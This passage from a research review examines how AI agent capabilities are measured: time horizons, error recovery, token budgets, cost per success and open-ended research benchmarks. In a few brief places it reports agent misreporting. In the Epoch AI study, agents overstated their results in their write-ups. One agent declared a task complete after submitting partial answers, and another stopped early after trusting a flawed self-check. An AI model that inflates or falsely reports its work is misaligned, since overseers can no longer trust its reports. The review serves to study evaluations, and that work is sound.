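To test the assumption, Zhao gave models chains of simple arithmetic. Each problem has a starting number and two lists of numbers. At every step, the model multiplies its last result by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. A 24-step problem is the first half of a 48-step problem, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps comes from the length of the task.

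Models can make more mistakes on the same early steps when a problem is longer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the problem continued to step 48. In a second experiment, Zhao looked at runs that were still correct after step 18. Of these, 1.8% went wrong on steps 19–24 when those were the last steps, compared with 13.4% when 24 more followed. Success fell further for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which was 31.5 percentage points less likely to get the first 48 steps right when the problem had 96 steps.

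The longer input caused much of the drop in accuracy. For Qwen, lengthening the lists lowered accuracy on the first 24 steps by 11.5 percentage points, even when the model had to report only 24 results. The longer lists added 144 tokens to the prompt, a tiny fraction of what a current model can take in.

Zhao also gave Qwen steps 25–48 as a fresh problem, starting from the correct 24th result, and its error rate fell back to about that of a short problem. Dividing a long job into shorter ones can therefore restore accuracy if someone can check the result at each handover.

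The experiment shows that the prefix assumption can fail in a way that makes the hazard appear to rise. It tested two fairly small models on arithmetic, with no tools or feedback, so it can't show how large the effect is in METR's suite. Zhao advises evaluators to build tasks of different lengths with the same opening steps, and to record whether each run is still correct at a fixed point.

### Errors that compound and errors that agents repair

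An agent with tools can often detect its own mistakes. Suppose each action has a 1% chance of introducing an error that would ruin the result. An agent that never repairs its errors will complete a 60-action task 55% of the time. If it repairs half of them, it will succeed 74% of the time, and if it repairs nine in ten, it will succeed 94% of the time. Better recovery can thus lengthen an agent's horizon even if the agent makes just as many mistakes.

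An agent can fix a mistake only if it sees some sign that something is wrong. In the invoice example, the agent fixed the discount code because a test failed. Without that test, it would have continued with a broken program, and later changes might have relied on the error.

Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a newer model. GPT-4 often repeated the action that had failed, while the newer model was much more likely to adapt to a mistake. Agents still struggled in what the researchers call messier environments, especially those that gave no clear feedback or required the agent to look for relevant information.

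They estimate that success falls by about 8 percentage points per messy feature. If the same drop applied to GPT-5, three more messy features would reduce its success on one-hour tasks from 66% to 42%, the rate its logistic curve predicts for an ordinary task of nearly three and a half hours. This is only a correlation, so the messier tasks may also have been harder for other reasons.

In a November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems in full to find the earliest fault that led to each failure. The typical fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, or around the eleventh action in a 60-action run. The failure became visible after a further two thirds of the run. Wrong decisions and invented facts were common initial faults.

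In 72% of the runs, the agents could have noticed the error before the failure because something in the record, such as a tool's output or a message from another agent, contradicted it. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or undid the faulty change. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

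The study does not establish that the start of a task is the most dangerous part. The researchers looked for the earliest fault in each run, and a run can continue long after the agent has gone wrong. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" spent the last 81 of its 98 actions waiting, so its mistakes fell in the first 17% of the run. If it had given up sooner, the same mistakes would have counted as late ones. The study also includes no successful runs, so it cannot show how often agents make similar errors and recover. Most of the runs were attempts to answer research questions, with medians of 33 and 9 steps in the study's two main groups.

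The study shows that agents can fail for a long time before anyone notices. An evaluator who sees only the final result cannot tell whether the agent misunderstood the task early on or made a mistake five minutes before the end.

### What a multiple of human time is worth

METR's charts use a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 looks like the same advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether those two steps are equally difficult for AI by reanalysing the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks in METR's revised suite. They replaced METR's straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of the time humans take with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

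The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so going from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than going from 30 to 300 minutes. This is a serious problem for the half-life model, which predicts that an agent with a ten-minute half-life will succeed on 87% of two-minute tasks and 13% of thirty-minute tasks. If the two kinds of task are almost equally difficult, the success rates should be similar.

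Nguyen and Fithian also tested their curve on task families they had left out when fitting it. It predicted results better than a straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, their curve and the straight line nearly coincide.

Their analysis also offers some support for METR's trend. They estimated each model's general ability on an arbitrary scale as well as its horizon, and after rescaling, the ability scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes are wrong. Nobody knows whether the line stays straight for tasks of several days, which are now needed to measure the newest models. If it flattens again there, horizons would jump with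 little improvement in the models, and if it steepens, progress would seem to stall.

The 80% horizon is also ambiguous, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. It can mean the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success over all tasks is 80%. The second length is much shorter, because the hard tasks pull the average down. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that this choice changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. Moss also fitted four different growth curves to METR's results, and they fit the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts.

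Errors in the human times add further uncertainty, which METR's intervals leave out. In November 2026 ErnestScribbler included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, which widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 12 hours could be anything from about 5 to 28. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

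ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible bias in the published doubling time. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger contractors, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and the true doubling time is shorter than the published one. Testing for this would require METR to release data on who attempted which task.

Agents succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and horizons on METR's tasks have grown rapidly. Both findings hold up under all these checks. The value of any particular horizon is much less certain, and an 80% horizon also depends on which question the analyst meant to answer. The half-life model is still useful for showing how small risks add up, but its predictions are wrong at both ends of the range. The results on finished tasks do not show that agents become either more or less reliable during a run. A company that needs 95% reliability on its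 own four-hour jobs would learn more from running an agent on fifty of them than from any of these curves.

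## Experiments that vary the agent's budget

Every success rate in the previous section comes from runs with a cap on tokens, turns (cycles of the loop), hours or money. A cap can turn a success into a failure, as the two-million-token cap did in the invoice example. Caps keep tests affordable, but they cut off the longest tasks first, so a low cap can make a capable agent look worse at long tasks than it is.

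A run that hits its token limit might have failed even with a larger budget. In a joint exercise by several countries' AI institutes, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. A much larger budget barely raised its success rate. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) asked agents to build cheap programs that match what the underlying model can do. A limit of five million tokens stopped 21 of the 60 runs. When the researchers repeated those 21 and let them exceed the limit, the total number of runs that fell clearly short of the model's own performance dropped only from 48 to 47. One agent submitted a partial file of answers and declared the task complete after using about 1% of its tokens, so a higher limit would not have helped it.

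The opposite mistake is to conclude that an agent can't benefit from more tokens when it has only been tested on small budgets. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), DeepSeek v4 Pro gained almost nothing on Cybench as its budget rose, but its runs had a low cap, which left little room for a gain.

To test whether a bigger budget causes a better score, the evaluator has to change the budget, not just compare runs that used different amounts of computing. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.55 between computing used and score over 312 runs, comparing only runs of the same agent and model. But an agent may keep running because its search is going well, so the correlation does not show that the extra computing raised the score.

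### Success at every budget up to 50 million tokens

An evaluator can test many budgets with one set of long runs. If the software records how many tokens each run used before it first succeeded, the success rate at any lower budget *B* is the share of runs that succeeded within *B* tokens. Plotting this share against *B* gives a curve of success against test-time compute, the computation an agent uses while working on a task.

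*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK's AISI published in March 2026, plots such curves for private hacking tasks from AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Older models usually levelled off early because they lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes. Models from November 2025 onwards kept improving at budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allow. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have counted those tasks as unsolved.

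Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% at two million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 25 points over 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points each. At that rate, the model gains the first 5.4 points when the budget rises from two million to four million tokens per run, but gaining another 5.4 beyond 50 million would require 50 million more.

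Both organisations tested only hacking tasks, and AISI says that its samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to estimate the true success rates precisely. METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, also points out that long runs can show how an agent would do on a smaller budget only if its behaviour doesn't depend on the budget it expects. An agent that knows it has two million tokens may immediately try the attack most likely to work, while one that expects 50 million may spend the first two million mapping the system. The long run would then understate what the agent can do with a small budget and exaggerate the gain from a large one. METR does not know how large this distortion is in practice. Separate runs at each budget would measure it but cost more.

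### What a success costs

At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. Costs add up when evaluators repeat runs over many tasks, so they want to know when to stop spending. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on one hard task, at an invented price of $1 per million tokens. Five runs succeed, after 4, 6, 8, 9 and 18 million tokens. The other five never succeed. A run stops when it succeeds or reaches the budget cap.

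| Cap (million tokens) | Cost of all ten runs | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | 0 | none to divide by |
| 5 | $49 | 1 | $49 |
| 10 | $87 | 4 | $22 |
| 20 | $145 | 5 | $29 |
| 50 | $295 | 5 | $59 |

With a low cap, the evaluator pays for ten attempts and gets almost no successes. The cost per success falls as the cap rises to the point where most successes occur. Beyond that point the cost per success rises, because the extra money goes mainly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake or is stuck. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks.

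AISI suggests looking for the lowest point of the curve to avoid overspending. In the example, that would mean capping the budget at 10 million tokens and reporting a success rate of 40%, although the agent can reach 50%. The lowest point is useful to a buyer who wants successes cheaply, but somebody assessing danger needs the higher success rate, because an attacker who badly wants to get into one network may be willing to pay $58 for one more success.

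### Seven benchmarks, with uneven gains

AISI then looked beyond hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks and added existing results from two AISI cyber evaluations. They used one scaffold and gave every model ten runs per task. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the limits that other evaluators typically use. Where those limits vary, the gain is measured from the highest.

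| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Limit in the study | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

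*More compute, more capability*, AISI's July summary of this research, reports that going from one to ten million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. The two software rows seem to contradict this, but both results are right. Extra tokens help a great deal with software up to several million, and the more generous evaluators already allow that many. The math gain is less certain than it looks, because the study used only twelve FrontierMath problems, so each is worth more than eight points.

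All ten models tested on AISI's 71 hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, while all six tested on HealthBench levelled off within 16,000. AISI's explanation is that more computing helps where an agent can check its own work, by running code or trying an exploit, and does little where feedback is weak or missing. That fits the hacking and software results, but McFadyen and colleagues leave other explanations open for HealthBench. The models may lack the medical knowledge, the automatic grader may fail to reward better answers, or the scaffold may not suit the task.

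The rules for submitting answers also affect the gains. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. In half the runs, the software told the agent whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. The feedback is realistic for an agent hunting for a password in a network, since it finds out by itself whether it has succeeded, but someone who asks an expert question usually has no answer key. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro.

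Newer models gained more from large budgets, and McFadyen and colleagues distinguish three reasons. A newer model can solve tasks that earlier ones could not (reach), solve the same tasks in more of its runs (reliability), or solve them with fewer tokens (efficiency). Reach improved on all six benchmarks they could analyse this way, reliability on five and efficiency on four. These improvements are averages, however, and AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

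### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI compared the human time for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve each one. The relationship is a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)ᵃ, with *a* between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person eight times as long therefore needs between 4.3 and 8 times as many tokens. AISI used the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task, so wasteful runs are unlikely to be the only cause of this pattern. Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend.

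The exponent is uncertain. AISI's rounded examples (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week) imply a much steeper rise than an exponent of 1. Agents also solve short tasks more often, which gives more chances of a success that uses unusually few tokens and makes the law look steeper. A token cap has the opposite effect, because it removes the long-task successes that use the most tokens. It is still safe to conclude that a fixed budget restricts long tasks more than short ones.

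The token budget has a large effect on time horizons. AISI estimated 80% horizons for its hacking tasks at different budgets, counting a success only if it came within the budget. For the best current models, the horizon was roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

A larger budget also makes progress look faster, because older models gain less from it. Suppose it doubles an old model's horizon and multiplies a new one's by seven. The ratio of their horizons then grows by a factor of 3.5, which adds 1.8 doublings over the same period. For models from the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so each doubling took about 63% as long. Dividing AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling by 1.6 would mix two periods, because that estimate,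 which used the smaller budget, went back to late 2024.

### Smooth averages and abrupt successes

In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found that an agent's successes on one task tend to cluster around a particular number of tokens. Its success rate on that task therefore climbs steeply over a narrow range of tokens, even when its average success rate across tasks rises steadily.

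An agent's average score can rise steadily with its budget even if no single task improves gradually. Suppose a suite has five tasks, and the agent always fails each task below a certain budget and always succeeds above it. If the thresholds are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 million tokens, each doubling of the budget lets the agent solve one more task, so the average rises by 20 points per doubling. That rate depends on how the thresholds happen to be spaced. There may be no sixth task with a threshold of 32 million, so an evaluator who extends the trend is guessing at the difficulty of tasks the agent has yet to solve. Jorgensen and colleagues report that it is hard to predict which new tasks a new model will solve.

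The clustering also explains why one long run differs from many short ones. If an agent has a 10% chance of finding the answer in every million tokens, however long it has been working, one run of ten million tokens has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of success. That is the same as the chance that at least one of ten separate million-token runs succeeds. But if a task always takes between six and ten million tokens, because the agent has to map a network before it can attack it, the long run always succeeds and the short runs never do, because each starts from nothing.

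Jorgensen and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for success varies too little to fit the first picture. They model a run as a random walk that can move backward as well as forward on its way to a solution, and they approximate each task's success curve with an S-shaped curve.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs on the same total budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing five million tokens among ten runs raised the chance of at least one success from 42% to 61%, and splitting began to help at a total of only about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, splitting helped only once the total reached nine or ten million tokens, and it raised success from 62.5% to 65.3%. Three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison probably slightly overstates the benefit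 of short runs, because the software ended a run when the agent had submitted three equivalent answers in a row, so many long runs never used their full budget.

### Bigger tasks or more spending per task

If agents succeed at longer tasks only because companies let them spend more, the progress on METR's chart may be less useful than it looks. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* points out that the chart omits the cost of the work. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the best agents become less competitive with people even as they manage longer tasks, and eventually nobody will pay for the next increase.

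But the tasks have grown as well. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $5. If a later agent does a ten-hour task for $50, the cost of a run has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs 5% of what a person would. Progress like this can continue without making agents uncompetitive. If the one-hour task itself came to cost $50, spending per unit of work would have risen tenfold. The agent would then cost half as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it cost five times as much.

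AISI's power law supports the first description, since an exponent of 1 or less means that the tokens needed per hour of human work stay level or fall as tasks get longer. Its horizons suggest that the second is partly true as well. Raising the cap twentyfold lengthened the best horizon sevenfold, so the cap per hour of human work nearly tripled, from 1.25 to about 3.6 million tokens. The two results are compatible because the power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while an 80% horizon requires the agent to succeed most of the time. Many runs also finish well below the cap, so actual token use may have risen less. For now, even a $60 run costs far less than fourteen hours of a security specialist's time.

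### What an evaluator should report

A reader needs to know at least what the limit was, but often cannot find out. McFadyen and colleagues looked at 61 sources, including company reports and leaderboards, that describe tests on the five public benchmarks. Of these, 42 gave no token limit, 47 gave no time limit, and 34 did not give the number of runs per task.

Whether a budget limits time or tokens can change which model looks better, because a token limit would restrict some models that a time limit would not. In *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark of algorithm design, GPT-6 Luna took under a minute per problem but used about 200,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the larger GPT-6 Astra. Across eleven models, the rank correlation between time and tokens was only 0.47, where 1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order.

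The most useful result to publish is the whole curve of performance against budget, with the share of failed runs that ended at the budget limit. McFadyen and colleagues also recommend stating how many answers an agent could submit, what feedback it received, and whether the budget went into one run or several. They recommend comparing old and new models at matched budgets over a wide range. METR would add that the agent should know its budget and how the evaluator will score its work.

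AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which are large enough that a bigger budget would not extend what a model can do. An evaluator could approximate one by doubling the budget until the agent solves no new tasks, but would have to repeat this for each new model, since newer models benefit from more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues use a simpler check, the slope at the end of the curve of success against budget. If success is 60% at 25 million tokens and 62% at 50 million, the slope is 2 ÷ log₁₀ 2, or 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in budget. They call growth weak when the slope is below one point. This agent's slope is above that, so its 62% is a lower bound on what it can do.

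For some dangers, an affordable test may never reach the level of spending that matters. Brown argues in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* that safety frameworks should take account of realistic use with high budgets. According to slides for Stanford's CS224R course (2026), typical safety evaluations cost under $100, while a state could easily spend $10 million. That gap is almost seventeen doublings. AISI's range of 2.5 to 50 million tokens covers little more than four, too few to justify extending a straight-line trend across the whole gap.

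Cheaper tests can answer some questions. Jorgensen and colleagues could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at one million tokens, while the full evaluation took five runs on each of 107 tasks, with a budget of 50 million tokens per run. At $10 a run, the full version would cost over $5,000 per model. Evaluators can also reduce the number of repeated runs. The tool in AISI's *Optimal stopping* stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise or has settled, and adds runs when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, since the test may be meant to detect a rare success. It saved 57–97% of the planned runs without affecting the scores, but it was tested on public benchmarks such as mathematics questions and writing tasks, where runs are short and evaluators can plan a great many. A team that can afford only five runs of a 50-million-token task has far fewer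 runs to cut.

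## Open-ended research tasks scored on a scale

Much research has no fixed end point, unlike a pass-or-fail task, where further work is pointless once the agent has passed. For example, a researcher who cuts a training run from four minutes to two can still try for one minute. On open-ended tasks like this, an agent repeatedly proposes a change, tests it, and keeps or discards it, and the evaluator scores the result on a scale. Much of AI researchers' work is making training faster and models better, so these tasks are relevant to whether AI could speed up its own development.

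### RE-Bench and the value of extra hours

RE-Bench, which Wijk, Lin and colleagues at METR published in November 2024, established the format for this kind of task. In each of its seven tasks, people and agents get a starting solution and a fixed time to improve it. One task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model without changing what the script does. Others are to write a fast program for a graphics processor and to train a language model without division or exponentials, which standard designs rely on.

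The raw results come in different units, such as seconds and prediction error, so Wijk and colleagues convert them to a common scale:

score = (*y* − *y*₀) / (*y*₁ − *y*₀)

Here *y* is the result, *y*₀ is the starting solution's result, and *y*₁ is the result of a strong reference solution. When the aim is speed, *y* is the logarithm of the running time. If the starting script takes 240 seconds and the reference takes 120, a version that takes 60 seconds scores 2, because it halves the time twice and the reference halves it once. The scale doesn't make tasks equally hard, since the difficulty of scoring 1 depends on how good the reference solution is.

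Sixty-one experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The best agents, built on 2024 models, scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours per task. With eight hours, the experts narrowly led, and with 32 they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours are the total across separate attempts, and only the best attempt counts, so the comparison doesn't show what one person could do in 32 hours.

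A two-week programming contest from 2022 does show single long efforts. Its problem, a puzzle on a grid, has no known best answer. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 improved quickly for a few hours and had levelled off by the end of their 24-hour runs. The top human contestants improved more slowly at first but kept going for days and finished far ahead. This comparison favours people, because it includes only the contestants who turned out to be the best, and the agents ran for no more than a day.

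RE-Bench's crossover comes from tests of models that are now two years old. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that agents have since beaten expert results on several tasks of this kind. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results on a version of the speedrun called the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun.

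People can also work on such tasks with an agent's help. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, much as in RE-Bench, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, assigned at random. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. METR counted only active human work, so the figure measures how much of a researcher's time the newer model saves, not how much sooner the job is done. No group worked unaided, so the pilot can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI.

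### The expenditure horizon

Hours are an awkward unit for comparing agents with people, because an agent can run many experiments at once and an hour of its work may cost far more or less than an hour of a researcher's time. In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents and people by cost instead.

Picture a chart with total spending along the bottom, including the cost of experiments, and the score up the side. One curve shows the score an agent reaches for each amount, and another shows the score people reach. On most current tasks, METR expects the agent's curve to rise steeply and then flatten, while the human curve starts lower and keeps climbing. The expenditure horizon is the spending at which the human curve overtakes the agent's. In symbols, it is the largest *x* for which

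*s*ₐ(*x*) ≥ *s*ₕ(*x*)

where *s*ₐ is the agent's score and *s*ₕ is the human score.

Suppose a company wants a program to run faster. Spending *x* thousand dollars on an agent makes it 4√*x* percent faster, and spending the same amount on people makes it 2*x* percent faster.

| Spending | Agent's speed-up | Human speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 4% | 2% |
| $4,000 | 8% | 8% |
| $9,000 | 12% | 18% |

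The expenditure horizon is $4,000, the point at which the agent no longer saves money over human work. The agent's first $1,000 buys a speed-up that would cost $2,000 in human work. Beyond that, each extra dollar buys more speed-up from people, so the company should switch to them rather than spend the full $4,000 on the agent, provided the agent hasn't used up the improvements that people would have found most cheaply.

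METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that each 1% cut in training time costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 and five days per run. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%, which gave it a horizon of $3,300. That horizon depends heavily on the rough estimate of human costs. It falls to $120 if people need only $1,000 per 1%, and rises to $14,400 if they need $10,000.

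The measure will also stop working if agents improve enough, because an agent that beats people at every level of spending has no finite horizon. And if the two curves are nearly parallel, a small error can move the crossing a long way. The cost of reaching a fixed score is still useful in both cases, because it doesn't depend on where the curves cross. In the example, the agent reaches a 4% speed-up at half the cost of using people.

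### Why a score needs fewer runs than a pass

An evaluator learns more from each run by recording the score than by recording only whether it reached a pass mark. Suppose agent A averages 100 points, agent B averages 105, and each agent's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test at the 5% level.

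| What the evaluator records | A's result | B's result | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score | 100 on average | 105 on average | about 63 |
| Whether it reached 100 | 50% pass | 69% pass | about 99 |
| Whether it reached 120 | 2% pass | 7% pass | about 340 |

The high pass mark wastes information because almost every run fails. A run that scored 119 and a run that scored 80 both count as failures.

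Even so, METR gives two reasons to keep pass marks. An evaluator may have the resources to measure only one point on the human curve, such as the average score after eight hours. Progress on some tasks also comes in a single jump, so there are no intermediate scores to record.

When measurements are noisy, an agent that tests hundreds of versions and keeps the one with the best score is partly selecting for lucky measurements. In METR's NanoGPT runs, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their final versions were no faster than the starting point when METR measured them again. An evaluator should therefore score the final version using new measurements taken after the agent has chosen it.

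### Similar scores, different weaknesses

Two agents can reach the same score in very different ways. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, ran seven models three times each on 36 tasks, 756 runs in all, at a cost of about $100,000. The tasks included training models, speeding up software and writing programs for graphics processors, with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent had to save its work after each round of changes, which let the researchers score every saved version and calculate three measures of the process:

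- **Solution framing** is high if the agent finds a strong solution early. It is based on the best score so far at the early, middle and late stages of the run.
- **Execution** is high if the saved versions run and give correct results, with a deduction for failed builds along the way.
- **Feedback control** is high if the agent keeps its best result to the end and recovers quickly when a change makes things worse.

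GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro finished almost level, but the details of their runs differ.

| Average over all tasks | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Final score (0 to 1) | 0.663 | 0.652 |
| Solution framing | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Execution | 0.958 | 0.889 |
| Feedback control | 0.858 | 0.920 |
| Share of best score reached in first round | 45% | 84% |
| Scored rounds per run | 10.1 | 2.5 |
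| Credit for recovering from setbacks | 0.61 | 0.32 |

Gemini got most of its score from its first attempt and did little more after that. GPT-5.5 started with a lower score and improved over many rounds. A developer would want to get better opening ideas from GPT-5.5 and more continued experimentation from Gemini.

Gemini's higher feedback-control score is misleading. With only two or three rounds per run, Gemini had few chances to make its solution worse, and when it did, it recovered less well than GPT-5.5. Li and colleagues point this out. The solution-framing score is also less specific than its name suggests, because it depends on the scores of working programs. An agent with an excellent idea and a bug in its code would get a low framing score.

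The difficulties also varied by type of task. On GPU programs, agents had trouble finding and building a good solution but rarely lost one they had found. On model-development tasks, they nearly always produced something that ran but were worst at keeping their gains. Some models were also much less consistent than others. The strongest and weakest models were 0.237 apart on their average score over three runs, but only 0.122 apart on their best.

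Li and colleagues tested whether agents used what they had learned during a run by restarting them about halfway through with the current solution but without their history, notes or code comments. For six of the seven models, the next version of the solution scored 0.04 to 0.15 points lower on average without this material. In a few cases, keeping the history made the result worse because the agent stuck to an early wrong conclusion.

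High scores seldom came from new ideas. The researchers took the best of each model's three solutions to each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 classify them. They then checked by hand the ones it labelled as new approaches and confirmed only three. Most of the other solutions adapted or combined known techniques. That is often what an engineer should do, but it makes a high score on such tasks weak evidence that an agent could come up with a new research direction.

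### Stopping after 12 minutes

During a long task, an agent often has to rely on its own measure of progress because the evaluator hides the real scorer. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, gave Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, 12 hours for a problem from RSI-Exam, a set of long research tasks. The agent had to combine views of a scene from several positions into one three-dimensional model. It devised a test that measured how well the result agreed with a single reference view. The result scored high, so the agent judged its work excellent and stopped after 12.1 minutes, less than 2% of its time.

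A reconstruction can match one view and still lack every surface that is visible only from elsewhere. Zou and colleagues also tested a version of the model that they had trained on records of long tasks. The trained version left out one view at a time to check how well its method covered the scene, found the gaps, and changed the method. Its hidden score was 27% higher. The comparison shows why extra time may not help an agent that relies on a flawed test. The first agent's test already gave a high score, so the result didn't indicate any need to use the other 11 hours and 48 minutes. This is one example, which the researchers chose to show the benefits of their training, so it can't show how common the failure is.

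Other agents also leave much of their budget unspent. In *RSIGym* (2026), six agents tried to improve a language model on five benchmarks, with a budget of $500 per benchmark. Each agent's total spending was between $162 and $2,084, out of a possible $2,500. When the researchers doubled the budget for two of the agents on two benchmarks, no run used all of it, and the scores showed no clear trend. A test of returns to extra money should therefore plot scores against actual spending rather than the budget.

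In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), an agent running on Kimi K2.6 tried to make that same model better at repairing software by choosing new training data. The original model scored 33%, and none of the agent's seven attempts reached that, though the score rose from 10% to 21% between two consecutive attempts. The agent stopped after 12.3 of its 20 hours, with more than $1,200 left.

An evaluator can tell an agent to continue whenever it stops. Kirgis and colleagues note that the benchmark PostTrainBench did this with GPT-5.5. This gives a better estimate of what the model can do, but a worse estimate of what it would do if left alone for a day.

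### Tests of research judgement

Research also involves choosing a question, deciding what evidence would settle it, and recognising when an approach has failed. There is no obvious way to score this work, and researchers dealt with this in different ways in the second half of 2026.

Kinniment and colleagues had METR staff judge some of the work for their November update. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

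Evaluation design can also be scored automatically. In *EvalResearchBench* (2026), an agent builds a test that should reproduce the results of established benchmarks, and can revise it after trials. Even after revision, some tests cut off answers, ran out of budget or let a few heavily weighted questions dominate. This scoring is more repeatable than an expert's opinion, but it rewards agreement with existing benchmarks. METR's staff could also consider whether a new test was worth having.

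*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that measures results numerically instead of using a judge. The agent had to invent a training method as good as one recently published by human researchers, which the model had never seen. In that method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

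The evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues came closest to ordinary research. In what they call a shadow evaluation, they gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers, then asked original authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect a change in the data going into a certain kind of model. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own tokens and a separate budget for experiments.

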